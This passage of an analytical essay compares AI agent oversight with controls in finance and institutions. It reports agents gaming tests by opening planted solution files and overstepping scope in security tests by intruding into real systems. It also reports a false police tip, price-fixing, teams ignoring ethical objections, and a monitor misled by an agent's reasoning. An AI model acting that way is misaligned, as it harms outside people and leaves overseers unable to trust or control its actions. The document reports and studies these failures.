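| Changing a customer's record | Yes, if the database has only one way in | Yes | Rarely | The record, if the system kept the old version, but not decisions based on it |
| Sending a message | Often not, because email, chat and web forms are separate | The address, but not the content | Rarely | Rarely |

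Of the actions an AI agent can take, payments are the most like trading, because a company can cap what the agent spends per day and the cap will hold whatever the agent's reasons for spending. Messages are the least like trading, because a filter can count an email's recipients but can't reliably detect a promise of a refund that the company doesn't owe.

Companies can create some of these conditions themselves. The harness that turns a model's outputs into actions can serve as a gateway, since every tool the agent uses can pass through it. The harness is not enough if the agent can run programs it has written, because one approved action ("run this file") may start a program that performs thousands of operations and opens its own internet connections. The company then needs a second gateway around the computer running the program, which limits what the program can connect to and which passwords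 it can use. Neither gateway controls agents run by other organisations.

Measuring the harm is harder than building a gateway. Reid and colleagues describe software as a partial exception, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, checking an agent's work takes a qualified practitioner. In long-range planning, there may be no right answer to check against, and early errors compound in later steps. Even in software, tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for, and a security hole may do no damage until an attacker finds it months later.

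CIO's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026) describes a security test that shows why checking each action separately may not be enough. The test involved an IT support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, while handling a routine access request, the agent had pieced together a confidential reorganisation that nobody involved had clearance to discuss. Every step complied with company policy, and all permissions were set correctly.

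Like Knight's small orders, the steps were harmless individually but harmful together. A broker can solve this problem by adding up the orders' dollar values, but no similar sum can show that a policy document and an entry in the staff directory together reveal a secret. A company can still reduce the risk by giving the agent access to fewer sources at once, but it has to guess in advance which combinations are dangerous.

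Companies can make some of an agent's actions easier to undo. They can hold its outgoing emails for ten minutes, much as the delay before settlement gave exchanges time to cancel trades. They can also keep the old version of every record it changes, and release new code to 1% of users before the rest, as European firms limit a new trading algorithm. These measures all give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive, and they work only if a person or program checks for errors during the delay.

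### Emergency brakes for companies and markets

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks, as they do employees with access to important systems. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that his reason was that any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence, not that models are malicious. Companies already check powerful insiders' identities, limit their privileges and record what they do. Nadella wants separate software outside the model to control what it can reach and do.

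A broker's limits work that way, because they apply to an order regardless of how the trading program arrived at it. His seven principles also include an "emergency brake", which would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. Under these principles, no model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read.

The external limits are the most promising part of the proposal because they do not depend on anyone noticing a fault. The brake depends on someone noticing, which is also the weakness of a kill switch at a trading firm. The brake can also leave a task half-finished. This is less of a problem in trading, because an order that has not yet traded can be cancelled cleanly. But an agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave both of them wrong, so a company would have to design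 such tasks to stop safely at any point.

Breeden is concerned with failures that spread across a whole market. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England is exploring whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a research question and did not announce a plan. Her suggestion is sensible given what the five-second pause achieved in 2010, but China's four-day experiment is a reason to test any threshold in simulation first. The Bank is already experimenting with simulated markets of AI agents.

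Professional traders do not expect to hand over to AI agents soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Ordinary investors may do so sooner, because several retail brokers already offer tools that let AI agents trade for their clients, according to Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith. Those agents' orders pass through a broker and an exchange, and either can refuse them. But if many companies' agents began sending harmful messages or corrupting records at the same time, there would be no equivalent of an exchange to pause them all.

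## Do AI agents fail in the same ways?

AI agents also game measures, carry out badly written instructions and cause harm through their interactions. The evidence on gaming is better for AI agents than it was for officials or firms, because researchers can give a model the same kind of task hundreds of times and count how often it games the measure, which they couldn't do with a Soviet factory or a Wells Fargo branch.

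### How often do AI models game a test?

Researchers who measure gaming by AI models, or "reward hacking", first have to decide what counts. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test built from long engineering jobs, counts an attempt only when the agent's commands show that it was trying to game the test, for example by editing the program that collects the scores. AI models read every run, and people then check each finding. A stated intention can support a finding but is not required, because some models write out much more of their reasoning than others.

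*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reduces the need for such judgements by planting bait. It takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test and adds an "admin" folder containing the official solution and the checks used to score the work. Software records every time an agent opens one of these files. Five leading models of August 2026 attempted each task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened any of these files.

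| Model | No warning | Told to avoid any vulnerability | Told that an information leak may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 60 | 52 | 7 | 16 |

The "no warning" column probably overstates the gaming. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them, and some agents may have treated them as ordinary reference material. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the solution, and offered to redo the task without it.

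The next column shows what happened when the agents were asked not to cheat. As Roth and colleagues argue, this is the most realistic condition, because an overseer can make that request but rarely knows which loophole an agent will find. The request roughly halved the gaming by four of the models and did not reduce Gemini's. Naming the loophole worked much better, but an overseer who can name a loophole can usually close it. Even when the loophole was named, GLM-5.2 ran scripts from the forbidden folder in one task, and afterwards reasoned that the instruction banned reading them but not running them. All these rates are minimums, since the software could detect only the planted bait.

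Agents opened the bait more often on harder tasks, much as gaming at Wells Fargo grew when staff could not meet their targets honestly. But the timing differed: half of the first openings came in the first quarter of a run, so the agents often weren't using the bait as a last resort.

How often a model games varies from test to test. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other tests. In ImpossibleBench, the automatic checks contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by violating the task. The models did so in 78% to 100% of cases. In EvilGenie, which also tests programming agents for gaming, they gamed at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 gamed the most of the four on the planted files and the least on the impossible tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study that planted loopholes in games, likewise found that a model's rate in one setting did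 not predict its rate in another. Estimates of gaming in the English health service also varied widely between studies.

The multitask model predicts more gaming when the pressure on a measure is stronger, and some direct evidence from AI models supports this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found gaming rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without R1-Zero's extra training for high scores, gamed in 0.6% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models suggestive. The comparison covers only one model family, and the survey advises against combining rates from different tests into a single rate.

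### When a better score doesn't mean better behaviour

Developers test models for bad behaviour before release, and those test scores are proxies too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways to behave better in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looks much less like the test, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on documents that explain how Claude should act and why.

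This is the same problem as teaching to the test, except that no one was trying to cheat. The score rose because the model had learned something narrower than its developers wanted. The remedy is a second test that the original training did not target, like the one that exposed the false gains in Chicago's classrooms.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also had to look beyond its older tests. It had reported substantial progress on scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but its later case studies describe agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. These case studies used invented scenarios, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary work.

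Developers can also create pressure on a proxy when they choose which model to release. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models of 2026, and had to choose between them. Only the first version practised on tasks designed to teach it where to stop. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle blocked the work, and training rewarded the model only if it accepted failure.

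The second version scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. The tests measured the risk of misbehaviour too imprecisely to outweigh an easily noticed gain in usability.

A later experiment suggests that the omission made the released model more likely to argue its way around evidence or rules. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training, gave it a wider range of these practice tasks, and scored how far each version did this, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the copy with more practice. The scenarios were not part of the training, but there were only 12 of them, and an AI model did the scoring.

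### Wrong instructions and real intrusions

Anthropic's September 2026 report examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had asked each model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the exercise covered. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that protect released products.

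A false statement and a missing boundary are faulty rules. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet as intended would have prevented all four incidents. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because the models had ignored or misread strong evidence that the systems were real.

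The models differed in how they responded to the faulty instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would probably have helped in that case.

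Mythos 5 was harder to correct. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and more signs that the system was real did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 had apparently adopted the interpretation that let it continue the task instead of the better-supported one.

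Unlike Knight Capital's program, an AI agent can sometimes question its instructions, but this is not yet a dependable safeguard. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model continued attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic also tested several models in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate tests based on ordinary programming work, the models tried to get outside their permitted area at rates ranging from 70% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem better, although a model may act differently when it can tell a test is artificial.

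Learning to game flawed tasks in training may be part of the cause. Anthropic suspects that it makes models more willing to cross other boundaries. In a simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, none of eight standard Claude models carried out the attack. A version that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to game tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies' models because Anthropic changed the training on purpose, but the simulated attack was simpler than the real one.

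Incidents have also occurred when testers gave a model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did this with Mythos 5 in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

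Less dramatic failures occurred outside security work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on access to data or submitted forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The known cases had minimal impact. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

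In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The instruction was faulty, since anyone who performs made-up tasks on live websites will eventually submit something false. But most people would have stopped when they saw what the form was for, and the instruction implicitly relied on that kind of judgement. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the failures. The summary adds that ambiguous tasks also come up every day in ordinary use.

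### How did the incidents come to light?

Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected in the first three incidents had noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The site removed the package within an hour, but the removal did not reveal where the package had come from.

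Anthropic found the incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced the first three on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

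The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports no further cases as serious as the first four. Those four cases involved seven runs, but seven in 481 million is not a useful estimate of the risk, because most of the other runs gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing. The British tests did provide that opportunity, and about a fifth of their runs went out of bounds.

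Investigators of older failures often had to reconstruct events from altered figures or deleted documents. Investigators of the AI agents had a detailed record of each model's actions, but still needed up to seven months to find the evidence. Knight's staff had a similar problem on a smaller scale with the 97 emails that nobody read. Detailed records are now easy to keep, but someone still has to know what to search for in them.

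Automatic monitors can do some of the searching. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor, which is also an AI model, classified the actions as causing no real harm because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Planners who relied on factories' own reports made much the same mistake. For AI agents the fix can be simple, at least in this case, because the monitor can check the actions without using the agent's explanation.

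That monitor caught the other two incidents it was tested on. But it would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model had not stated the harm in its reasoning, so discarding the reasoning altogether would also lose useful evidence. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that can block an action, and they reliably caught all the behaviour in the test. However, they had an advantage because their designers already knew what kind of incident to look for.

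Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police of the false tip on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks after Claude submitted it (CBS News, 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter prevented the harm without detecting the tip's source, which Anthropic's review found too late to have prevented anything. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

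Concealment, a familiar pattern in human organizations, is largely missing from these incidents. Volkswagen employees lied to regulators and deleted documents, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four intrusions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. That makes agents' records more useful than those of a firm that is covering something up. Overseers can't rely on agents being this open, however, because an agent in Anthropic's invented scenarios hid a change to a program.

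Anthropic has since given METR wide access, initially for eight weeks, to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. METR is better placed than Anthropic to question the company's explanation. But Anthropic chose METR, just as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there.

### Why did teams of agents behave worse than one agent?

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and testing each one separately can miss failures in how they work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 for both.

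In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client who wanted a result such as higher profit or lower costs. The researchers based each task on conduct that had led to action by a US federal agency, including the false accounts at Wells Fargo and Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who exchanged emails. The single agent received a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate their discussion before it wrote a proposal.

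In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which misinformation tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. A managing agent divided the work among programming agents, which approved one another's changes.

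On average across the tasks, teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. The ethics measure was narrow. Proposals were scored on how well they followed principles adapted from those Anthropic had published for Claude, and programs on the share of misinformation they recommended or of sepsis cases they missed.

Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which earned a high ethics score and a low business score. Refusals could have produced the whole difference between single agents and teams, so Shen and colleagues removed them from the comparison. The gap in ethics scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so more than three-quarters of it remained. In a task about painkiller sales, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.16 for ethics, while teams averaged 3.42.

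The transcripts suggest two causes, the first of which is the division of work. A single agent saw the whole task, but an agent on a team that prepared financial projections or searched the web saw only its own part, and limits that the manager had not written into that part tended to disappear. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, whereas 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

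In one pair of runs, the client wanted at least 5 million views and misinformation in less than 5% of the top 50 recommendations. The single agent's program recommended 20% misinformation and attracted 2.7 million views, while the team's program recommended 88% and attracted 4.1 million. The team's documentation said that the system should minimise misinformation, but a different agent had written the ranking code, which gave misleading articles a higher priority. The documentation also gave the limit as 20% instead of the client's 5%. The team's program recommended more misinformation because nobody had checked the code against the documentation.

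The second cause is that agents that noticed a problem often failed to correct the others. In the consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but other agents ignored them and left them out of later messages. The Dutch tax authority treated its own legal adviser's warnings similarly, but her superiors had careers and a policy to protect. The agents had neither, so a team can sideline an objector without the usual office motives.

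Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps failed to close the gap. In the transcripts, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One had developed a more balanced way to rank articles, yet approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Like the Citigroup trader's clicks, these approvals recorded that a check had taken place, but not that anyone had considered the problem.

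AI models scored the proposals, so the scores should be treated with some caution. Under the business rubric, graders had to mark down a proposal that switched to a more ethical problem than the client's, so some of the trade-off between business and ethics was built into the scoring. To check the ethics scores, people rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from teams 0.38, a smaller gap in the same direction as the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal. The two software tasks avoid these grading problems because the researchers could run the programs and count the results.

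A newer model might simply be more cautious everywhere, or it might reduce the particular problem that teams have. To separate the two, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and fitted the equation

score = baseline + β₁(team) + β₂(newer model) + β₃(team and newer model)

where each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between a team and a single agent is β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. For the ethics of the consultants' proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, β₁ was −0.483 and β₃ was +0.438. The gap therefore shrank to −0.045. It nearly closed in the hospital task too, from −0.154 to −0.007. In the news task it stayed at −0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount.

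Better models may therefore remove much of this failure, but not reliably. The researchers also tried 90 team structures, and the choice of structure made little difference. The gap was large for another Claude model, Sonnet 4. It did not generally appear for two OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5 Mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails. All five models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe team than of how often this happens.

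### Do language models keep prices high?

The pricing programs in earlier experiments learned through hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error. Language models may not need that practice, because they have already learned from a vast amount of text, including accounts of how businesses compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, the agents were setting prices above the competitive level.

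Small changes in the instructions affected how high the agents set their prices. Agents charged less when the instructions reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. A firm could therefore unknowingly raise prices across a market by choosing a phrase that looks harmless. Reid and colleagues list this sensitivity to wording among the general weaknesses of language models. The agents' written plans also mentioned avoiding price wars, which suggests that they kept prices high partly for the same reason as the simpler programs.

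GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and the market was again a simulation. But a more recent case suggests that the behaviour has not disappeared with better models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took part in price-fixing during a business test and wrote a justification for it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

Unlike a simple pricing program, whose table of estimated profits contains no rule against price fixing, a language model can produce the correct rule when asked and then break it when profit is the goal. Asking an agent whether it would fix prices is therefore a poor test. A competition authority would learn more by placing several agents in the same simulated market and watching what they charge.

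## What changes when the agent can be copied?

Fifty clerks on the shop's help line will have different habits and blind spots, but if the shop runs fifty instances (running copies) of one AI agent instead, a mistake made by one is likely to turn up in the others. Copying also changes what it means to hold an agent responsible, and it gives overseers some powers they never had over officials.

### What gets copied

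A developer or company can copy three parts of an agent. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The instructions describe the agent's job and its rules. The memory holds notes and files from earlier work.

A flaw affects every agent that shares the part containing it. A flaw in the weights affects every agent built on that model, including agents at competing companies, while a wrong sentence in the shop's instructions affects only the shop's agents. Shared memory can spread a flaw while the agents are working. If one instance wrongly writes in a shared file that valid order numbers have seven digits, the others may start refusing refunds as soon as they read it.

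Copies of an agent don't always act alike, because models usually generate text with some randomness and each copy has received different inputs. A fresh copy can therefore usefully check another copy's work, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

Copying also helps attackers, because once they find an input that fools one copy of a model, they can use it against every copy. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition program labelled it a gibbon.

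### When three reviewers are no better than one

Suppose three reviewers check every payment a company makes, and each misses 10% of the errors. The value of having three reviewers depends on whether they miss the same errors.

| How the reviewers' mistakes are related | Chance that all three miss an error |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% |
| The reviewers share one fate half the time and are otherwise independent | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 5% |
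| Identical | 10% |

In general, if *n* reviewers each miss a share *p* of errors, and they share one fate a fraction *s* of the time, then

P(all miss) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*pⁿ*

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. If *s* is 0.5, a hundred reviewers would still miss 5% of errors. If *s* is 0.1, three reviewers would miss about 1.1%.

A company can estimate *s*, the share of errors that two reviewers are bound to either both catch or both miss, by planting errors and measuring how many of the ones the first reviewer missed the second also misses. That fraction will be *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*, where *p* is the chance that a reviewer misses an error. If *p* is 10%, the second reviewer will miss 10% of them when the two are independent and 55% when *s* is one half.

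Correlated failure is also harder to prepare for. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten will fail per day. If they fail independently, the company will rarely see more than 20 failures in a day, and a small team can deal with them. If they always fail together, none fail on most days, but all 1,000 fail about once every hundred days.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

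Buying the reviewer from another developer probably reduces *s*, but less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

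Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or basic design. But larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. One likely reason is that developers train on much of the same text.

The 60% figure is not an estimate of *s*, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to *s*. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance alone. A simplified version of their measure corrects for this:

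similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two of the reviewers whose results are tied together half the time would agree on 91% of cases. Correcting for the 82% agreement expected by chance gives (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, which equals *s*.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Part of the similarity could come from the tests, since good models will appear to make the same mistake whenever the official answer is wrong. The models in both studies are also now old. Still, a company should measure how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap before relying on a second developer.

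Human reviewers aren't independent either. They may have had the same training or fear the same manager. For years, Dutch judges upheld the same harsh reading of the childcare benefits law. A hard limit, such as a cap on payments, avoids this problem.

### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

One fault copied to many computers can do a lot of damage, even when no AI model is involved. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had software protecting Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and regularly sent them small files describing new threats. On 19 July, it sent a file that made the software look for a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows.

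According to CrowdStrike's analysis, earlier files had never used the 21st input, so testing had missed the mismatch. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution, but CrowdStrike sent the threat files to everyone at once. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Copying had spread the fault within minutes, but by then many computers were crashing before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

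CrowdStrike now sends these files to a small group of computers first. Breeden cites the case as a reason for financial authorities to expect more disruptions that hit several firms at once. She asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems. Separation is essential because a backup that runs the same software is likely to crash too.

### Would AI traders all sell at once?

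Copies of one agent could cause harm in a market even if none of them is faulty. Suppose 100 funds each sell their shares once prices fall by a set amount. Ten funds sell after a 1% fall, ten more after a 2% fall, and so on up to 10%. A 3% fall makes 30 funds sell, and the other 70 can buy. Now suppose all 100 use the same model and sell after a 3% fall. A 2% fall causes no selling, so the market looks calmer than before, but a 3% fall makes every fund sell and leaves none to buy.

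Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues that competition could push markets towards this second arrangement. If AI traders perform better than people, investors will move their money to them and human traders will leave. Firms may then agree on the best way to build such a trader and see little profit in trying anything else. Human traders can each take in only some of the information, which makes them less efficient but keeps their strategies varied. As more money follows one strategy, traders have to borrow more to maintain their returns, so a shock does more damage.

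His precedent is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. In the mid-1990s, its success led other funds and banks to hire mathematicians and pursue similar trades. The fund almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Those traders had no common model to copy, so imitation alone can produce herding.

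Variety may not return even if a crowded strategy makes the opposite strategy more profitable, because the opposite strategy may pay off only in a crisis, and investors may not wait years for one. Hall calls his view an intuition and accepts that AI traders might be as varied as people.

In an early experiment, *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models into a trading game in which human players often create price bubbles. In some markets all the traders were instances of one model, and in others different models competed. The models generally kept prices near the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's. Both results fit Hall's picture of a market that is less diverse and more efficient in normal times, but the game did not test how a large market responds to a shock.

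Central banks are now building a more realistic test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow simple rules, under the same controlled conditions. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* poster, researchers plan to identify what makes the agents act alike, see whether this amplifies stress, and test ways to change it. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England cited such work in April when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

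The Bank's public statements show growing concern about AI in markets. In October 2025 Hall told the same committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 11 November 2026 he gave a talk called *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*), in which he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

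The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and warns that financial firms are becoming more closely connected through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank is concerned about deposits as well as trading. If many savers use the same AI assistant, it could move their money out of a troubled bank within minutes of a news story.

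The Bank still considers there to be limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. In an October survey, 80% of responding firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures suggest there is time to act on the results of Project Logos. But the survey counted firms rather than models, so it doesn't show how many of the agents are copies of one another.

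### Which copy is responsible?

Financial firms need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter. A name and a signature usually establish this for an employee's transaction, but when an agent has been copied, the instance that acted may have stopped running long before anyone asks.

An agent that can be copied is harder to dismiss. Suppose an instance at the shop's help line promises a customer a refund the shop doesn't owe. The manager can stop that instance, but if she starts another with the same weights, instructions and memory, she has in effect rehired the same clerk. For the dismissal to work, she has to change whichever of the three caused the promise, in every instance.

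An agent's record is evidence about a particular combination of weights, instructions, memory and tools, whereas a clerk's record is evidence about a person who will be much the same next month. An agent's record can build up very quickly because every instance contributes to it, but it can lose much of its value overnight if the developer replaces the model, even if the product keeps its name.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the legal problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that authorised the change.

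Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a person, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by identifying lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need thick identity because people cannot watch everything their agents do. The law will therefore sometimes have to penalise an agent directly, and penalising the wrong agent has no deterrent effect.

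### A company behind each agent

As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Because every A-corp must have identifiable human owners, the certificate would provide thin identity.

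Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave control to an agent with different goals would risk losing those resources, so it would have reason to choose and audit its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of resources and disappear. Those that survived would act like single agents with coherent goals, and would try not to break the law because paying damages would drain their resources.

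The first half of the proposal is stronger. A certificate tied to an owner would help investigators even if money did not influence AI agents, though a simple register of agents and owners might do much the same without creating a new kind of company. It would also need to be compulsory, because owners with something to hide would not volunteer.

The second half has more problems. Wells Fargo had a clear legal identity and a great deal to lose, but gaming still went on there for years. Markets also select for companies that keep their resources, and companies that break the law can keep theirs if they are rarely caught. And an owner could give an A-corp too little money to pay for the harm it did.

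An AI manager's surest way to get a subordinate that shares its goals may be to start a copy of itself. The incentive that makes an A-corp coherent would then fill it with agents that have the same blind spots. Different A-corps could also run the same model, so a single flaw could make a thousand legally separate companies fail, and bankrupting one would not remove the flaw from the others.

Arbel and colleagues discuss other objections, including that the proposal treats AI systems too much like people. Their case for penalising AI agents is practical and does not depend on the agents being conscious. They also consider whether an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and whether people would gradually lose power to AI-run companies. This loss of power seems an especially serious worry for the proposal, because it gives AI agents control of property to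 make them easier to govern.

### What an overseer can do with copies

An overseer can test copies of an agent thousands of times before giving it real work. An agent that fails a share *q* of cases will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. An agent that passes 3,000 such tests in a row therefore probably has a failure rate below 0.1%. No employer could put a job applicant through 3,000 trials, and the applicant would learn from the early ones.

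This only works if the tests resemble the real work and the agent behaves the same way in both. The number of copies also matters. A failure rate of 0.1% may be excellent for one clerk, but agents that handle a million cases a day could fail in 1,000 of them.

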